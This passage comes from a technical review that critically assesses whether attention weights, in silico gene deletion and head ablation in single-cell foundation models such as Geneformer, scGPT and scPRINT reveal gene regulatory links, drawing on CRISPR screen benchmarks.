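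Summing a column of attention scores discards which genes the attention came from, so the resulting lists contain no links between genes. Identifying markers doesn't require links, because a marker only has to be associated with a cell type. But simply comparing expression between cell types also finds markers, so recovering them is weak evidence that attention adds anything.

### Geneformer's attention to transcription factors

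*Transfer learning enables predictions in network biology* (Theodoris, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) examined the 24 attention heads of the first Geneformer in endothelial cells (which line blood vessels) from the human aorta. In 20% of the heads, or about five, transcription factors received significantly more attention than other genes. Some heads gave more attention to the central regulators than to the genes at the edge of a network around NOTCH1, a gene involved in heart valve disease. The team had mapped this network earlier with perturbation experiments. The abstract concludes that pretraining had encoded the network's hierarchy in the attention weights.

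Neither test shows whether a head connects specific pairs of genes, such as a transcription factor and its target. A head could pass both by giving high attention to the same few hundred transcription factors, whichever gene it is updating.

The paper also contains a simpler explanation. In several unrelated cell types, the heads that favoured central genes also consistently favoured the genes at the top of each cell's ranking. Geneformer's scaling tends to rank transcription factors higher because their typical expression is lower than that of other genes. A head that attended only to top-ranked genes would therefore favour transcription factors, and perhaps central regulators, without any information about what they regulate. Comparing transcription factors with other genes at the same rank would distinguish the two explanations.

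### scGPT's comparison of perturbed and control cells

Cui and colleagues wrote in their 2023 preprint that comparing attention weights between the pretrained and fine-tuned models reveals gene interactions specific to a cell type or a perturbation. In the version published in 2024, they compared attention maps from control cells with those from cells in which a CRISPRi screen had repressed a transcription factor. If a gene's attention to the factor stood out, they treated the gene as a likely target and checked it against databases of binding sites and pathways.

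Reading attention from perturbed cells is a better design than reading it from unperturbed cells, because the experiment intervened on the regulator. But it is hard to tell what attention adds. Lowering the expression of a regulator R changes the expression bin that the model receives for R, and therefore R's key. This can change the attention from every other gene to R, even if no other gene in the cell has responded. If other genes have responded, their expression already shows it. To add anything, the attention-based list would have to outperform a list of genes ranked by change in expression, which needs no foundation model.

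Agreement with a binding database also depends on how many genes the database lists as targets. If it records binding near 60% of the genes in an analysis, 20 genes picked at random will include 12 "confirmed" targets on average. A protein can also bind near a gene without affecting it.

### The general recipe for an edge score

Most later attempts follow a simpler recipe, which needs no perturbed cells. Researchers run a set of cells $C$ through the model, save the attention weights after the softmax, and average them over a set of heads $H$:

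$$s_{ij}=\frac{1}{|C|\,|H|}\sum_{c\in C}\sum_{h\in H}a^{(c,h)}_{ij}.$$

Here $a^{(c,h)}_{ij}$ is the share of gene $i$'s attention that goes to gene $j$ in cell $c$ and head $h$. Researchers then rank all pairs by the edge score $s_{ij}$ and count how many of the top pairs appear in a reference such as TRRUST. In *scPRINT*, for instance, Kalfon, Samaran and colleagues (2025) scored scGPT by averaging the heads of its last layer over 1,024 cells of each type.

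Each step loses information. Saving only the weights discards the value vectors, which can reverse the order of importance, as the earlier two-gene example showed. The softmax also makes each weight a share of a fixed total, so the average weight is 0.002 in a cell with 500 genes and 0.0005 in a cell with 2,000. The same weight can therefore be strong in one cell and ordinary in another. Attention weights are also never negative, so an activator and a repressor look alike.

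Averaging attention over heads can hide a gene pair that only one head weights heavily. Suppose one head out of 24 gives a pair a weight of 0.24 and the others give it zero. Its average is 0.01, which ranks it below a pair that gets 0.02 from every head. *Applications of transformer-based language models in bioinformatics* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2023) describes how a transformer concatenates the heads' outputs and multiplies them by a learned matrix instead of averaging them, so some heads can affect the result far more than others.

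Averaging attention over cells requires a choice about cells that don't express one of the two genes. If they count as zero, the score partly measures how many cells express both genes, which is co-expression again. If they are excluded, a pair can rank at the top based on only a few cells. Either way, averaging mostly hides a link that exists only in a rare cell state.

Comparing the scores with a database can't restore any of this. Scores that favour well-studied transcription factors also do better in the comparison, because those factors have the most entries. According to a LessWrong post on the *mechanistic interpretability of biological foundation models*, simple properties of single genes explain most of the signal in such edge scores.

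### Deleting genes from Geneformer's input

The laboratory results that made Geneformer well known came from another method, in silico deletion, which changes the input, like the mutation tests on DNA models. Theodoris and colleagues removed a gene from a cell's ranked list, ran the model again, and compared the new embeddings with the originals by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and falls as they diverge. Comparing the cell's average embedding shows how much the deletion changed the cell overall, while comparing individual gene embeddings shows which genes it affected most. The team imitated activation by moving a gene to the front of the list.

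The first test was whether the method could pick out known links. In fetal heart muscle cells, deleting GATA4, a transcription factor involved in congenital heart disease, affected its direct targets more than its indirect ones. Laboratory measurements of where GATA4 binds DNA had identified the direct targets. Deleting TBX5, which works with GATA4, gave a similar result. Deleting both had a larger effect on the genes that both proteins bind than the sum of the two separate effects.

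Deleting a gene gives better evidence about the model than an attention map does, because the deletion causes the change in the embeddings. But it doesn't quite simulate a knockout. Removing one gene moves every gene below it up a place, so some of the change may come from the shift in ranks. Cosine similarity also doesn't show whether a target's expression would rise or fall. The larger problem, as in the example of R, S and T, is that a model that has learned to predict S from T will change its embedding of S when T disappears, even though T doesn't regulate S. Direct targets may respond most strongly only because they are the most tightly co-expressed with their regulator.

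The team ranked genes by how much deleting them disturbed heart muscle cells in the model. One of the top 25 was TEAD4, a transcription factor that they considered a new candidate. When they knocked it out in small pieces of heart tissue grown from stem cells, the tissue contracted with significantly less force per unit area. In an interview in *Current opinions on large cellular models*, Theodoris credits this discovery to in silico perturbation, the simulated deletion of genes.

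The team also used Geneformer to look for treatments. They fine-tuned it to distinguish heart muscle cells from 9 healthy hearts, 11 with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy (a thickened heart muscle) and 9 with dilated cardiomyopathy (a stretched and weakened one), then searched for gene deletions that moved diseased cells towards the healthy state. Knocking out either of two candidates for dilated cardiomyopathy, GSN or PLN, significantly improved contraction in heart tissue carrying a damaged copy of titin, the most common genetic cause of the disease.

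These experiments intervened on real cells, so they show that the three genes affect contraction. They are weaker evidence of how well the model chooses genes, because biologists already knew that PLN inhibits heart contraction, and three successes alone don't give a success rate. Measuring how well the model chooses would require testing genes chosen at random, or by a simpler method, in the same tissue. None of the experiments tested an attention weight, although people often cite the attention analysis and the laboratory results together as if one supported the other.

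### scPRINT and the choice of heads

scPRINT is a foundation model designed from the start for inferring gene networks. Kalfon and colleagues trained it on more than 50 million cells and replaced the usual guessing of hidden genes with three tasks. The model has to restore a cell's expression profile after the team has artificially thinned out its RNA counts, rebuild the profile from a compact embedding alone, and predict labels such as cell type and disease. The reasoning is that a model needs reliable links between genes to repair a damaged profile. But co-expression is also enough for that.

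Each gene token combines the gene's expression with its position in the genome and an embedding of its protein from ESM2, a protein language model. This extra information could help the model find real interactions, but the model might also assign high attention between two genes because they are neighbours on a chromosome or make similar proteins.

To get a network, the team averaged either all the attention heads or a selection of them. To select heads, they fit a simple classifier to half of the known links in a reference and kept the heads that best predicted those links. They compared the results with several other methods, including GENIE3, an older program that finds, for each gene, the other genes whose expression best predicts its own.

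| Reference | What counts as a link | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Omnipath | A curated connection, mostly from the literature, in any cell type | scGPT recovered 42% more links than GENIE3, and scPRINT 67% more |
| Embryonic stem cells | A transcription factor binds near the gene, and the gene responds when the factor is disrupted | scPRINT did best; scGPT and Geneformer could be worse than random |
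| Genome-wide Perturb-seq in K562, a leukaemia cell line | The gene's expression changes significantly when another gene is shut down | GENIE3 beat scPRINT's average of all heads; heads selected on this reference beat GENIE3 |

scPRINT's most interesting result is its lead on the stem-cell reference, because that reference comes closest to a list of direct causal links. Kalfon and colleagues take this as a sign that the model separates direct from indirect links better than the others, but add that this needs more testing. The reference covers only a few dozen transcription factors, and the scores varied a lot. On Omnipath, every method had very low absolute scores, partly because many of Omnipath's links hold only in certain cell types.

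Heads selected with Omnipath didn't help on the K562 data and had no clear benefit on the stem cells. Each reference list favoured a different set of heads, so there is no single gene network in the attention. Selection picks the heads that most resemble a given reference list. The resemblance is real, because the team tested the heads on links or cell types that they hadn't used for selection, but this approach makes attention an input to a supervised predictor. The tests don't show whether those heads matter for the model's own output.

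The team also changed the direction of the inferred links between tests. They swapped the rows and columns of the attention tables for the comparison with Omnipath, but not for the stem cells. They chose according to how links are distributed in each reference, such as whether a few regulators have most of the targets. This may be sensible for a benchmark, but it means the same attention weight counts as "A regulates B" in one test and "B regulates A" in the other, whereas the direction of a causal link can't depend on the reference used to test it.

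### Simulating different levels of a gene

*Towards Universal Gene Regulatory Network Inference* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) starts from the finding that single-cell foundation models are still far from satisfactory at inferring gene regulatory networks. It attributes this to pretraining, because learning to reconstruct expression often fails to capture regulation explicitly. The paper proposes two methods, Virtual Value Perturbation and Gradient Trajectory, which simulate different levels of a gene's activity and record the model's internal responses. These responses are then used as features that describe a pair of genes.

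The paper tests them on genes and datasets that were not available during training, and reports a significant improvement over existing methods. Unseen genes make the test more demanding because a method can't do well on them by remembering that a famous regulator has many targets. But the perturbations are virtual, so they show only how the model responds to a changed gene level. When a prediction agrees with a list of known links, the support for it is whatever evidence supports that list.

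### Central Dogma Transformer II

Most of these models were trained on unperturbed cells. In *Central Dogma Transformer II*, Ota (2026) trained a model directly on a CRISPRi screen of K562 cells, with 15,657 perturbed cells and 2,361 genes. One part of the model processes about 115,000 bases of DNA around the perturbed site, divided into 896 bins, and another processes the cell's gene expression. A cross-attention layer combines the two, with queries from the genes and keys and values from the DNA bins, so the attention map shows how heavily the model weights each bin for each gene. Ota calls the model an "AI microscope" because each map is supposed to correspond to one kind of regulation.

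Ota's headline result is that cross-attention falls on known regulatory sites 7.67 times more than expected, but this number applies only to binding sites of CTCF, a protein that helps fold DNA into loops. For each of 28 target genes, Ota took the 10% of bins with the most attention and measured what share of the CTCF sites in the window they contained. Random bins would contain 10% of the sites, so an average of 7.67 means the selected bins contained about 77%. The highest possible score is 10. In a separate test, Ota looked at CTCF sites and four other kinds of regulatory site around five genes whose perturbations the model had not seen in training. Of the 24 testable combinations of gene and site type, 23 were significantly enriched.

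The overlap is strong, but it may not come from the perturbation data. The DNA part of the model starts from embeddings made by Enformer, an earlier model trained to predict measurements of regulatory activity along the genome. Ota acknowledges that these embeddings already encode where regulatory elements are, but replies that the later layers, trained on the screen, transform them substantially. Those layers could easily preserve that information, though, and comparing attention with random bins doesn't show whether the overlap comes from the embeddings or the screen. A more informative test would repeat the measurement after training the model on shuffled perturbation labels, or with the later layers untrained.

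Ota also treats accurate predictions as evidence that the model has learned the cell's regulation. For the five held-out perturbations, the correlation between predicted and measured average changes was 0.84. The difficulty is in how the task is set up. For each gene in a perturbed cell, the model has to predict

$$\log_2\frac{\text{expression in this cell}+1}{\text{average expression in control cells}+1}.$$

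But the model receives the expression in this cell as its input, and each gene's control average is the same for every cell. If a gene's control average is 3 and its value in the cell is 1, the answer is $\log_2(2/4)=-1$, and the 1 is already in the input. The model could in principle do well by learning one constant per gene. It can't copy the values directly, because it compresses each cell into a summary before making its predictions. Learning which genes vary together helps it rebuild thousands of values from that summary, so high accuracy is again compatible with co-expression.

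Ota tested the intervention directly by setting a gene's expression to zero in the input and reading off the predicted changes. Their correlation with the experimental results was about 0.07. Ota plausibly attributes this to a complete knockout being far outside the training data. A low correlation would also be expected if the model mainly reconstructs the cell it is given and has learned little about the effects of changing one gene.

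Gradients, which measure the effect of very small changes to the input, did much better, with an average correlation of 0.82. But this compares how strongly a gene influences the model's predictions with how much that gene's own expression changes in the experiment. Ota recognises that these are different quantities and interprets their agreement as a sign that strongly affected genes tend to be regulatory hubs. Another possibility is that some genes vary a lot from cell to cell under any perturbation, and the model is sensitive to them for that reason. The same concern applies to the model's gene-to-gene attention. Of the 100 genes with the highest attention from GFI1B, a regulator of blood cell development, 28 were also among the 100 that changed most when the screen silenced GFI1B, compared with about 4 expected by chance, but the top 100 for an unrelated gene might overlap with that list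 almost as much.

Even a perfect match with CTCF sites would show only that the model attends to places where CTCF binds, and many of those sites may not affect the gene in question. To test for causation, a researcher would silence individual sites in the cell and check whether attention distinguishes the sites whose silencing changes the gene's expression from the rest.

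## Testing attention-derived gene links against CRISPR experiments

A CRISPR screen tests an attention map more stringently than a list of known links does. If a high edge score between two genes reflects regulation, silencing the regulator should tend to change the other gene's expression. *Systematic evaluation of single-cell foundation model interpretability* (Kendiukhov, 2026) reports extensive tests of this kind on Geneformer, with some analyses of scGPT. Kendiukhov posted an earlier version in February 2026, under a title beginning *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*. He also wrote the LessWrong post cited earlier, *mechanistic interpretability of biological foundation models*, so all three report one person's work.

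When experimenters silence a gene, attention and plain correlation are about equally good at predicting which other genes respond. Both do much worse than a score that doesn't depend on which gene was silenced.

### Recovering known links and predicting responses

Kendiukhov separates two tasks that earlier work often treated as one. The recovery task ranks pairs of genes by an edge score and tests whether pairs listed in a curated reference such as TRRUST rank near the top. The response task uses the score to rank all other genes by their link to one silenced gene and tests whether the genes that changed in the experiment rank near the top. A score can do well on one task and badly on the other, because silencing a gene also changes genes far downstream of it, while some of its direct targets hardly change.

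For the response task, Kendiukhov used a CRISPRi screen of K562 leukaemia cells, with 2,024 silenced genes and more than 640,000 cells. The edge scores came from 2,000 control cells with no silenced genes. Kendiukhov ran these cells through the version of Geneformer with 18 layers of 18 heads and averaged each layer's attention weights over heads and cells. The analysis covered the 2,000 most variable genes. A gene counted as responding if its expression changed significantly and by more than 0.5 on a logarithmic scale. This left 280 silenced genes to evaluate, and on average about 56 of the 1,999 other genes responded to each. Kendiukhov calculated an AUROC for each silenced gene and averaged the results.

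Picking the best of the 18 layers after seeing the results would have overstated attention's performance, so Kendiukhov chose layer 13 in advance. That layer had recovered TRRUST links best in an unrelated set of 497 brain cells.

### Attention, correlation and variance

Attention scored 0.704 in K562 cells, and the correlation between two genes' expression ranks, computed from the same control cells, scored 0.703. Kendiukhov then tried three features that describe a single gene and need no model: its variance across cells, its mean expression, and its dropout rate (the share of cells with no RNA count for it). All three scored higher than attention and correlation, and variance reached 0.881.

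| What ranks the genes | K562 | RPE1 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.704 | 0.747 |
| Correlation | 0.703 | 0.658 |
| Dropout rate | about 0.81 | 0.797 |
| Mean expression | about 0.84 | 0.851 |
| Variance | 0.881 | 0.866 |
| All three gene-level features | 0.895 | 0.942 |
| Change when attention is added | −0.0004 | +0.0001 |

A gene's variance in control cells does not depend on which other gene the experimenters silence, so ranking genes by variance gives the same list for every perturbation. That list still predicts the responses better than a score calculated for each specific pair of genes.

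A weaker score can still be useful if it contains information the stronger one lacks. Variance might identify genes that respond to almost any perturbation, and attention might identify which of those respond to a particular one. Kendiukhov tested this by fitting logistic regressions to all 559,720 pairs of a silenced gene and another gene, training on some silenced genes and testing on others. The three gene-level features together reached 0.895. Adding attention changed this by −0.0004 (95% interval −0.001 to 0), and adding correlation changed it by −0.002.

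Kendiukhov repeated the test with responding genes that were absent from the training data, with a more flexible model built from decision trees, and with other measures of success. The largest gain was 0.009, or less than 4%, in the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure that puts more weight on the top of the ranking.

Attention still falls far below variance when cross-validation picks the layer. It picked layer 15, which scored 0.743 and beat correlation for 161 of the 280 silenced genes. In the preprint's supplement, Kendiukhov also tried to include the value vectors, which a heat map leaves out, by comparing the vectors that two genes receive from an attention head. This scored 0.587 at the best layer, worse than the raw weights. However, the comparison doesn't measure how much one gene contributes to the other, because two genes receive similar vectors if they draw on similar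 sources.

### Other cells and another kind of perturbation

In RPE1 cells, a line derived from the human retina, the gene-level features again scored higher than both attention and correlation. Across 1,167 silenced genes, attention from layer 15 scored 0.747 and correlation scored 0.658, but adding attention to the gene-level features raised their score by only 0.0001. Kendiukhov concludes that attention in these cells is a better proxy than correlation for the gene-level features, but not a better indicator of regulation.

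Whether attention or correlation performs better also depends on which genes are ranked, so a researcher could make either method win by changing the list. The RPE1 analysis ranked about 3,300 genes, so Kendiukhov repeated it with the 2,000 most variable ones, as in K562. For the 418 silenced genes that both versions could evaluate, correlation was slightly ahead on the long list, at 0.723 against 0.699, but attention was far ahead on the short list, at 0.762 against 0.593. Kendiukhov takes this as a sign that attention is less sensitive than correlation to the choice of genes.

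In a smaller K562 dataset with 77 perturbed genes, attention did worse than correlation, at 0.55 against 0.65. Kendiukhov describes this as a CRISPRa experiment, which raises gene activity. But the paper cites a 2016 study by Adamson and colleagues as the source of the data, and that study is generally known as a CRISPRi screen, which lowers gene activity, so the label may be a mistake. If so, the result shows that attention's performance varies between datasets, but not that it fails for gene activation in particular. Kendiukhov also tested T cells and neurons, but with only seven perturbed genes each, which is too few to conclude anything.

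### Why the response task favours easily detected genes

A good map of direct regulation could be worse than variance at predicting which genes respond. In an invented example, experimenters silence a regulator R. Gene T is a direct target of R, but a second regulator compensates for most of the loss, so T's expression falls only from 10 to 9. This base-2 log change of −0.15 is too small to meet the threshold, so T counts as not responding. Gene B has no direct link to R, but it reacts to the stress of losing R, as it does to many other kinds of stress, and its expression rises from 4 to 7. Its log change is 0.81, so B counts as responding.

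Suppose the attention map gives the pair R and T a weight of 0.02 and the pair R and B a weight of 0.001. Ranking T above B is correct about direct regulation, but the AUROC counts it as an error. Now let the variance of T be 2 and that of B be 12. Ranking by variance puts B first, which the AUROC counts as correct. If B also reacts to fifty other perturbations, the AUROC counts the variance ranking as correct fifty more times.

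Changes are also easier to detect in active genes. If a gene averages 0.02 RNA molecules per cell, 100 cells contain about two molecules of it, too few to tell whether silencing another gene has halved that number. If a gene averages 10 molecules per cell, the total would drop from 1,000 to 500, which is easy to see. The genes listed as responders are therefore mostly active and variable ones, regardless of which genes regulate them.

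Another limitation, which the paper discusses less, is that only 14 of the 280 silenced K562 genes were transcription factors, according to the preprint's supplement. Most of the others make proteins that do not directly control the activity of particular genes, so there would have been few direct regulatory links for an attention map to show. Kendiukhov found the same pattern in both groups, but 14 genes is a small sample for a claim about transcription factors.

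The response task is thus a poor test of whether attention identifies direct targets, but a good test of many researchers' claim that a network derived from attention agrees with perturbation data. Anyone making that claim should first check whether a list of variable genes agrees with the data just as well. Ota's comparison for GFI1B in the previous section, for example, would need this check.

### Matched genes and planted links

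To control for how easily genes are detected, Kendiukhov matched every responding gene with five non-responding ones of similar mean expression, variance and dropout rate. Attention's score then fell from 0.704 to 0.609 in K562 and from 0.747 to 0.568 in RPE1. Adding attention to the gene-level features again made no difference.

The K562 results are hard to reconcile. If the matched genes were truly alike in all three features, a score of 0.609 would reflect information beyond those features, and adding attention to the regression should improve its predictions. The matching may have left differences in the features that the regression could still use. Alternatively, attention may rank genes slightly better than chance for each silenced gene, but its values may not be comparable across silenced genes, so a single regression for all of them loses the information. Either way, the matching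 test does not rule out a little pair-specific information in attention.

To check that the method could detect real links and that a result of zero was therefore informative, Kendiukhov simulated a dataset with known links among 300 genes, including 20 transcription factors with six to eight direct targets each. In three versions with different mixtures of direct and indirect effects, adding pair scores to the gene-level features raised the AUROC by 0.45 to 0.52. When Kendiukhov shuffled the labels that marked the true targets, the change was between −0.04 and +0.06.

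The simulation rules out a simple fault in the analysis, but it was an easy test because Kendiukhov had rescaled every gene so that its variance did not help predict whether it was a target. An AUROC cannot exceed 1, so a gain of 0.518 means that the gene-level features alone scored at most 0.482, which is no better than guessing. In the real K562 data they scored 0.895. The simulation therefore shows that the method finds links when nothing else predicts which genes are targets, but it doesn't show whether the method would find weak links when variance already predicts most of them. A simulation with realistic differences in variance would test this better.

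Kendiukhov presents another analysis as a positive control on real data. For nine transcription factors with at least four usable targets in TRRUST, attention from layer 13 ranked the known targets above other genes with an average AUROC of 0.654, and all nine factors scored above 0.5. This is encouraging, but the analysis evaluates the recovery task, so it does not show that the response test would have detected these links.

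### Late layers and known regulatory links

On the recovery task in K562, attention in layer 15 does beat correlation, with an AUROC of 0.750 compared with 0.649. Attention in the first layer (layer 0) scored 0.558. The test used 175 TRRUST pairs among the 2,000 genes. For known protein interactions, attention scored highest in the first layer, at 0.640, and near 0.5 in the last few layers. Kendiukhov suggests that early layers represent which proteins interact and late layers represent which genes regulate which, but labels this analysis exploratory.

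Known links are so rare among the about four million ordered pairs that a score of 0.750 is less useful than it sounds. In the preprint's supplement, Kendiukhov notes that the 1,000 pairs with the highest attention included no TRRUST pair in any layer. Since 1,000 randomly chosen pairs would contain about 0.1 known links on average, finding none isn't evidence against attention, but it also gives little reason to rely on the highest-ranked pairs.

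The result also doesn't carry over well to other data. In RPE1 cells, AUROC averaged 0.559 across 54 transcription factors and varied widely between them. In the brain cells, an older and smaller Geneformer scored between 0.444 and 0.549 when Kendiukhov pooled its attention, and scGPT scored between 0.46 and 0.51. Programs built to infer gene networks did no better on the brain data, scoring about 0.52, so part of the problem may be that TRRUST describes these cells poorly.

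Kendiukhov also randomly rewired TRRUST, keeping each gene's number of links but making the pairs wrong, to measure how much a score gains just by favouring genes with many links. Attention from layer 13 in K562 scored 0.63 on average against these rewired networks and only 0.66 against the real one. Most of its margin above 0.5 therefore did not depend on which regulator goes with which target.

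### Two controls with opposite results

Kendiukhov used two controls to test whether something simpler explains attention's success with TRRUST. The results seem to contradict each other, since one control removed about 76% of the signal and the other removed only 3%.

The control that removed 76% is called residualisation. Kendiukhov predicted each attention score from measures of the genes' expression, subtracted the prediction, and tested what was left. For example, if a pair's attention score is 0.010 and the predicted score is 0.008, its new score is 0.002. In layer 13, the AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.54, so its margin over random guessing (0.5) shrank from 0.16 to 0.04. Correlation scores lost only about 9% of their signal under the same control. In RPE1, attention scores lost about 88% of theirs.

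Kendiukhov measured how strongly attention scores in layer 15 were associated with being a TRRUST pair, before and after controlling only for co-expression between the two genes. The association fell from 0.363 to 0.353, so 97% of it remained.

Both results can be true because the two controls remove different things. Suppose attention depends only on how active a gene is. Suppose also that the known targets in TRRUST have an average activity of 3 and other genes an average of 1, perhaps because researchers have studied active genes more, and that both groups have the same correlation of 0.1 with the regulator. Attention will then rank the known targets above the other genes. Holding co-expression constant leaves 100% of this signal, because the two groups do not differ in co-expression, while holding activity constant removes all of it. An attention score can therefore pass the co-expression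 control even if it contains no information about regulation.

The real data seem closer to this example than to a map of regulation, especially given the result with the rewired networks. The two percentages are not strictly comparable because they come from different layers and different statistics, but the 97% alone is still not evidence that attention has found regulatory links. Kendiukhov writes in the published paper that the 97% shows late layers capturing "regulatory structure beyond co-expression". The evidence better supports the claim that these layers capture something beyond co-expression than the claim that what they capture is regulatory. Ranking the TRRUST pairs by variance or mean expression alone would test this directly.

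### Whether grouping similar cells helps

The paper also proposes a method for getting better networks, called Cell-State Stratified Interpretability (CSSI). The idea is that averaging over many kinds of cell can hide a link that exists in only one of them. If a link has a score of 0.5 in 200 cells and zero in 800 others, its average is 0.1. CSSI works in four steps:

1. Connect each cell to the 15 cells with the most similar embeddings in the model.
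2. Divide the resulting graph into groups of similar cells, typically five to seven.
3. Calculate an edge score for every pair of genes within each group.
4. Combine the groups, usually by keeping the highest score for each pair.

In the example, step 4 would restore the score of 0.5. Kendiukhov reports that CSSI improves the recovery of TRRUST links by up to 1.85 times on human brain data, as measured by F1. F1 combines the share of selected links that are correct with the share of correct links that the method selected.

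This may not be a result about attention, because the methods sections of both the preprint and the published paper describe the scores in step 3 as correlations between the genes' expression. If so, the foundation model only helps to group the cells, and its attention weights are not used. However, the results section and *mechanistic interpretability of biological foundation models* describe CSSI as a way of improving scores derived from attention.

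The 1.85-fold gain also seems to come from a simulation. The preprint's supplement lists it in a table of simulated experiments, for 600 artificial cells in six states, where F1 rose from 0.486 to 0.900. The method was given the true state of every cell, which is unknown in real tissue. The main text may be describing a separate brain experiment that happened to give the same figure, but the supplement's results for real brain cells are much more modest.

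For those results, Kendiukhov applied CSSI to Geneformer's attention in the 497 brain cells, layer by layer, and reports the best of several ways of combining the groups. The largest gain was 0.060, in layer 8, where the AUROC rose from 0.529 to 0.590. Layer 13, which already had the highest AUROC at 0.694, did not improve. In a test with blood cell types, CSSI found all 22 known links instead of 19, but this 1.16-fold gain was not significant after correction for multiple tests. According to the supplement, CSSI performed equivalently to the method that SCENIC, an existing program, uses to combine scores.

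The original reason for CSSI is not very solid either. Kendiukhov had noticed that scGPT's attention recovered fewer TRRUST links in kidney data as the number of cells rose from 200 to 1,000, in all nine runs. But only 51 of about 3.7 million pairs were in TRRUST, F1 was close to zero throughout, and the AUROC for the same scores improved from 0.86 to 0.93 as the number of cells rose to 3,000. With correlation scores, mixing more cell types at a fixed number of cells improved recovery, contrary to the dilution argument. Grouping similar cells still makes sense when a link may be specific to one cell type, but there is only weak evidence that it substantially improves attention maps.

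### The change of title and the evidence from other groups

The preprint's title said that attention captures co-expression rather than a unique regulatory signal. The published title makes a narrower and more accurate claim, that edge scores from attention add nothing to gene-level features for predicting which genes respond to a perturbation. The 97% result had already contradicted the old title, and in the preprint's supplement Kendiukhov named gene-level features, not co-expression between pairs, as the main confounder. Kendiukhov also dropped a suggestion that Geneformer's pretraining puts no recoverable regulatory structure into its attention, and added the two positive controls, having acknowledged in the preprint that no decisive positive control existed.

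The study covers two models. The response scores in the main text come from Geneformer, and the matching test and RPE1 analysis used only Geneformer. Kendiukhov has released the code, so other groups can repeat the analysis.

The closest independent test is the K562 comparison by Kalfon and colleagues from the previous section, in which GENIE3 beat the networks made by simply averaging attention, and Geneformer did poorly. When the team restricted the test to links from transcription factors, most methods' scores dropped sharply, but GENIE3's did not. They suggest that GENIE3 did well because the effects of a perturbation partly follow co-expression. These results agree with Kendiukhov's finding that attention has no general advantage over statistics computed directly from expression.

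It is harder to interpret why the heads they selected on part of the screen did well. A few heads may contain real information about regulation, but Kendiukhov's results suggest that the selection just picked heads that favour genes that respond to many perturbations. Every method in the comparison infers a network, so nobody knows whether a simple ranking by variance would have beaten GENIE3 too. So far, only Kendiukhov's analysis supports the finding that attention adds nothing to gene-level features.

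The models may still have learned about regulation, with that knowledge held somewhere other than in the attention weights. Kendiukhov writes in *mechanistic interpretability of biological foundation models* that the available evidence cannot distinguish this from the possibility that they learned nothing about it. Kendiukhov leans towards the second possibility, partly because Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found that none of five foundation models predicted the effects of perturbations better than simple linear baselines. But a model can predict badly for reasons unrelated to its attention. Testing whether Geneformer's output depends on the heads that match TRRUST best requires switching those heads off, which Kendiukhov also did.

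## Removing attention heads to see whether they matter

Researchers remove an attention head by setting its output to zero and running the rest of the model as usual. If the predictions get worse, they depended on that head. Two groups have used this procedure, called ablation, to compare heads that match known biology with heads that don't, and they reached opposite conclusions. Kendiukhov concluded that the matching heads in Geneformer are the easiest to do without, while a team in Toronto found that such heads matter more than others in DNABERT, the Nucleotide Transformer and scGPT.

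### Kendiukhov's ablations in Geneformer

Kendiukhov first rated each of Geneformer's 324 heads by how well its attention weights alone recovered TRRUST links. The AUROCs averaged 0.58, and the best five heads scored between 0.70 and 0.75. Kendiukhov then removed the top-ranked heads in groups and recalculated attention's score on the response task from the previous section. With all heads in place, that score is 0.704.

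Removing the top 5, 10 or 20 heads hardly changed the score, and removing the top 50 lowered it only to 0.701, a drop that was not statistically significant. Removing 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697, and removing the five heads that matched TRRUST worst raised it to 0.706. In *mechanistic interpretability of biological foundation models*, Kendiukhov calls this perhaps the most striking finding of the project.

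All of these effects are small. A drop of 0.007 means that about seven more of every 1,000 comparisons between a responding and a non-responding gene come out wrong. The random control is also weak, because the supplement lists only one result for each size of random set in the main experiment. Removing 10 heads lowered the score by 0.003, removing 20 lowered it by 0.007, and removing 50 lowered it by 0.0002, which was not significant. The very small p-value for the set of 20 shows that its effect was consistent across 280 silenced genes, but not that removing another 20 random heads would have the same effect. The result for 50 suggests that the choice of heads matters a lot.

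Kendiukhov tried two other interventions. In the first, a head keeps its value vectors but gives every token the same weight, which removes its attention pattern. Doing this to the five top-ranked heads left the score at 0.704, and doing it to the top ten left it at 0.703. The second intervention sets a feed-forward layer's output to zero. Doing this in layer 15, or in layers 13 to 15 together, left the score at 0.704. Kendiukhov interprets the agreement between the three methods as a sign that the relevant information is spread redundantly across the network.

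### Which layer the score came from

These results may have a simpler explanation. The score comes from a table of attention weights, not from Geneformer's predictions, and the baseline of 0.704 matches the earlier score for layer 13, Kendiukhov's main layer. A transformer computes its layers in order, so nothing after the attention step in layer 13 can change that layer's attention weights. If Kendiukhov took the score there, removing every head in layer 14 would leave it unchanged, whatever those heads do.

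The changes listed in Kendiukhov's supplement fit this explanation closely:

| What Kendiukhov removed | Position relative to the attention step in layer 13 | Size of the change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| All 18 heads in layer 14 | After | 0.0000 |
| Feed-forward layer 15 | After | 0.0000 |
| Feed-forward layers 13 to 15 | After | 0.0000 |
| Feed-forward layer 8 | Before | 0.0053 |
| 20 random heads | About 14 before, on average | 0.0071 |
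| 50 random heads | About 36 before, on average | 0.0002 |

Removing two more sets of heads, chosen by a ranking that favours late layers, also changed the score by 0.0000. The supplement gives p-values for most comparisons but none for these two or for the first three rows of the table. Their absence would make sense if all 280 differences were exactly zero, because the statistical test would have nothing to rank.

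This is an inference, since the paper does not specify which layer's weights the ablation runs used. It also assumes that each layer number refers to the same layer in every analysis. Anyone could check both points in the code Kendiukhov released.

If the inference is right, it could also explain why removing random heads did more harm. Attention recovers TRRUST links best in the late layers, so many of the 50 top-ranked heads probably come after layer 13, where removing them cannot affect the score, while most heads in a random set come before it. But this doesn't explain everything. Removing the top five heads changed the score by 0.0002, so at least one of them presumably lies in or before layer 13. And removing 50 random heads made almost no difference, even though about 36 of them should have been able to affect the score.

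Kendiukhov checked that the interventions had changed something inside the model. Flattening the attention of the ten top-ranked heads shifted Geneformer's raw output scores by a cosine distance of 0.021, compared with 0.001 for ten random heads. Kendiukhov puts the ratio at 23, using unrounded figures, and takes this as proof that the interventions were not too weak to matter. But in the model's own output, which this check measured, the heads that match TRRUST had much more effect than random ones, which is closer to what the Toronto team found. The heads' position may explain this too, because a late head has fewer layers after it to dampen the change.

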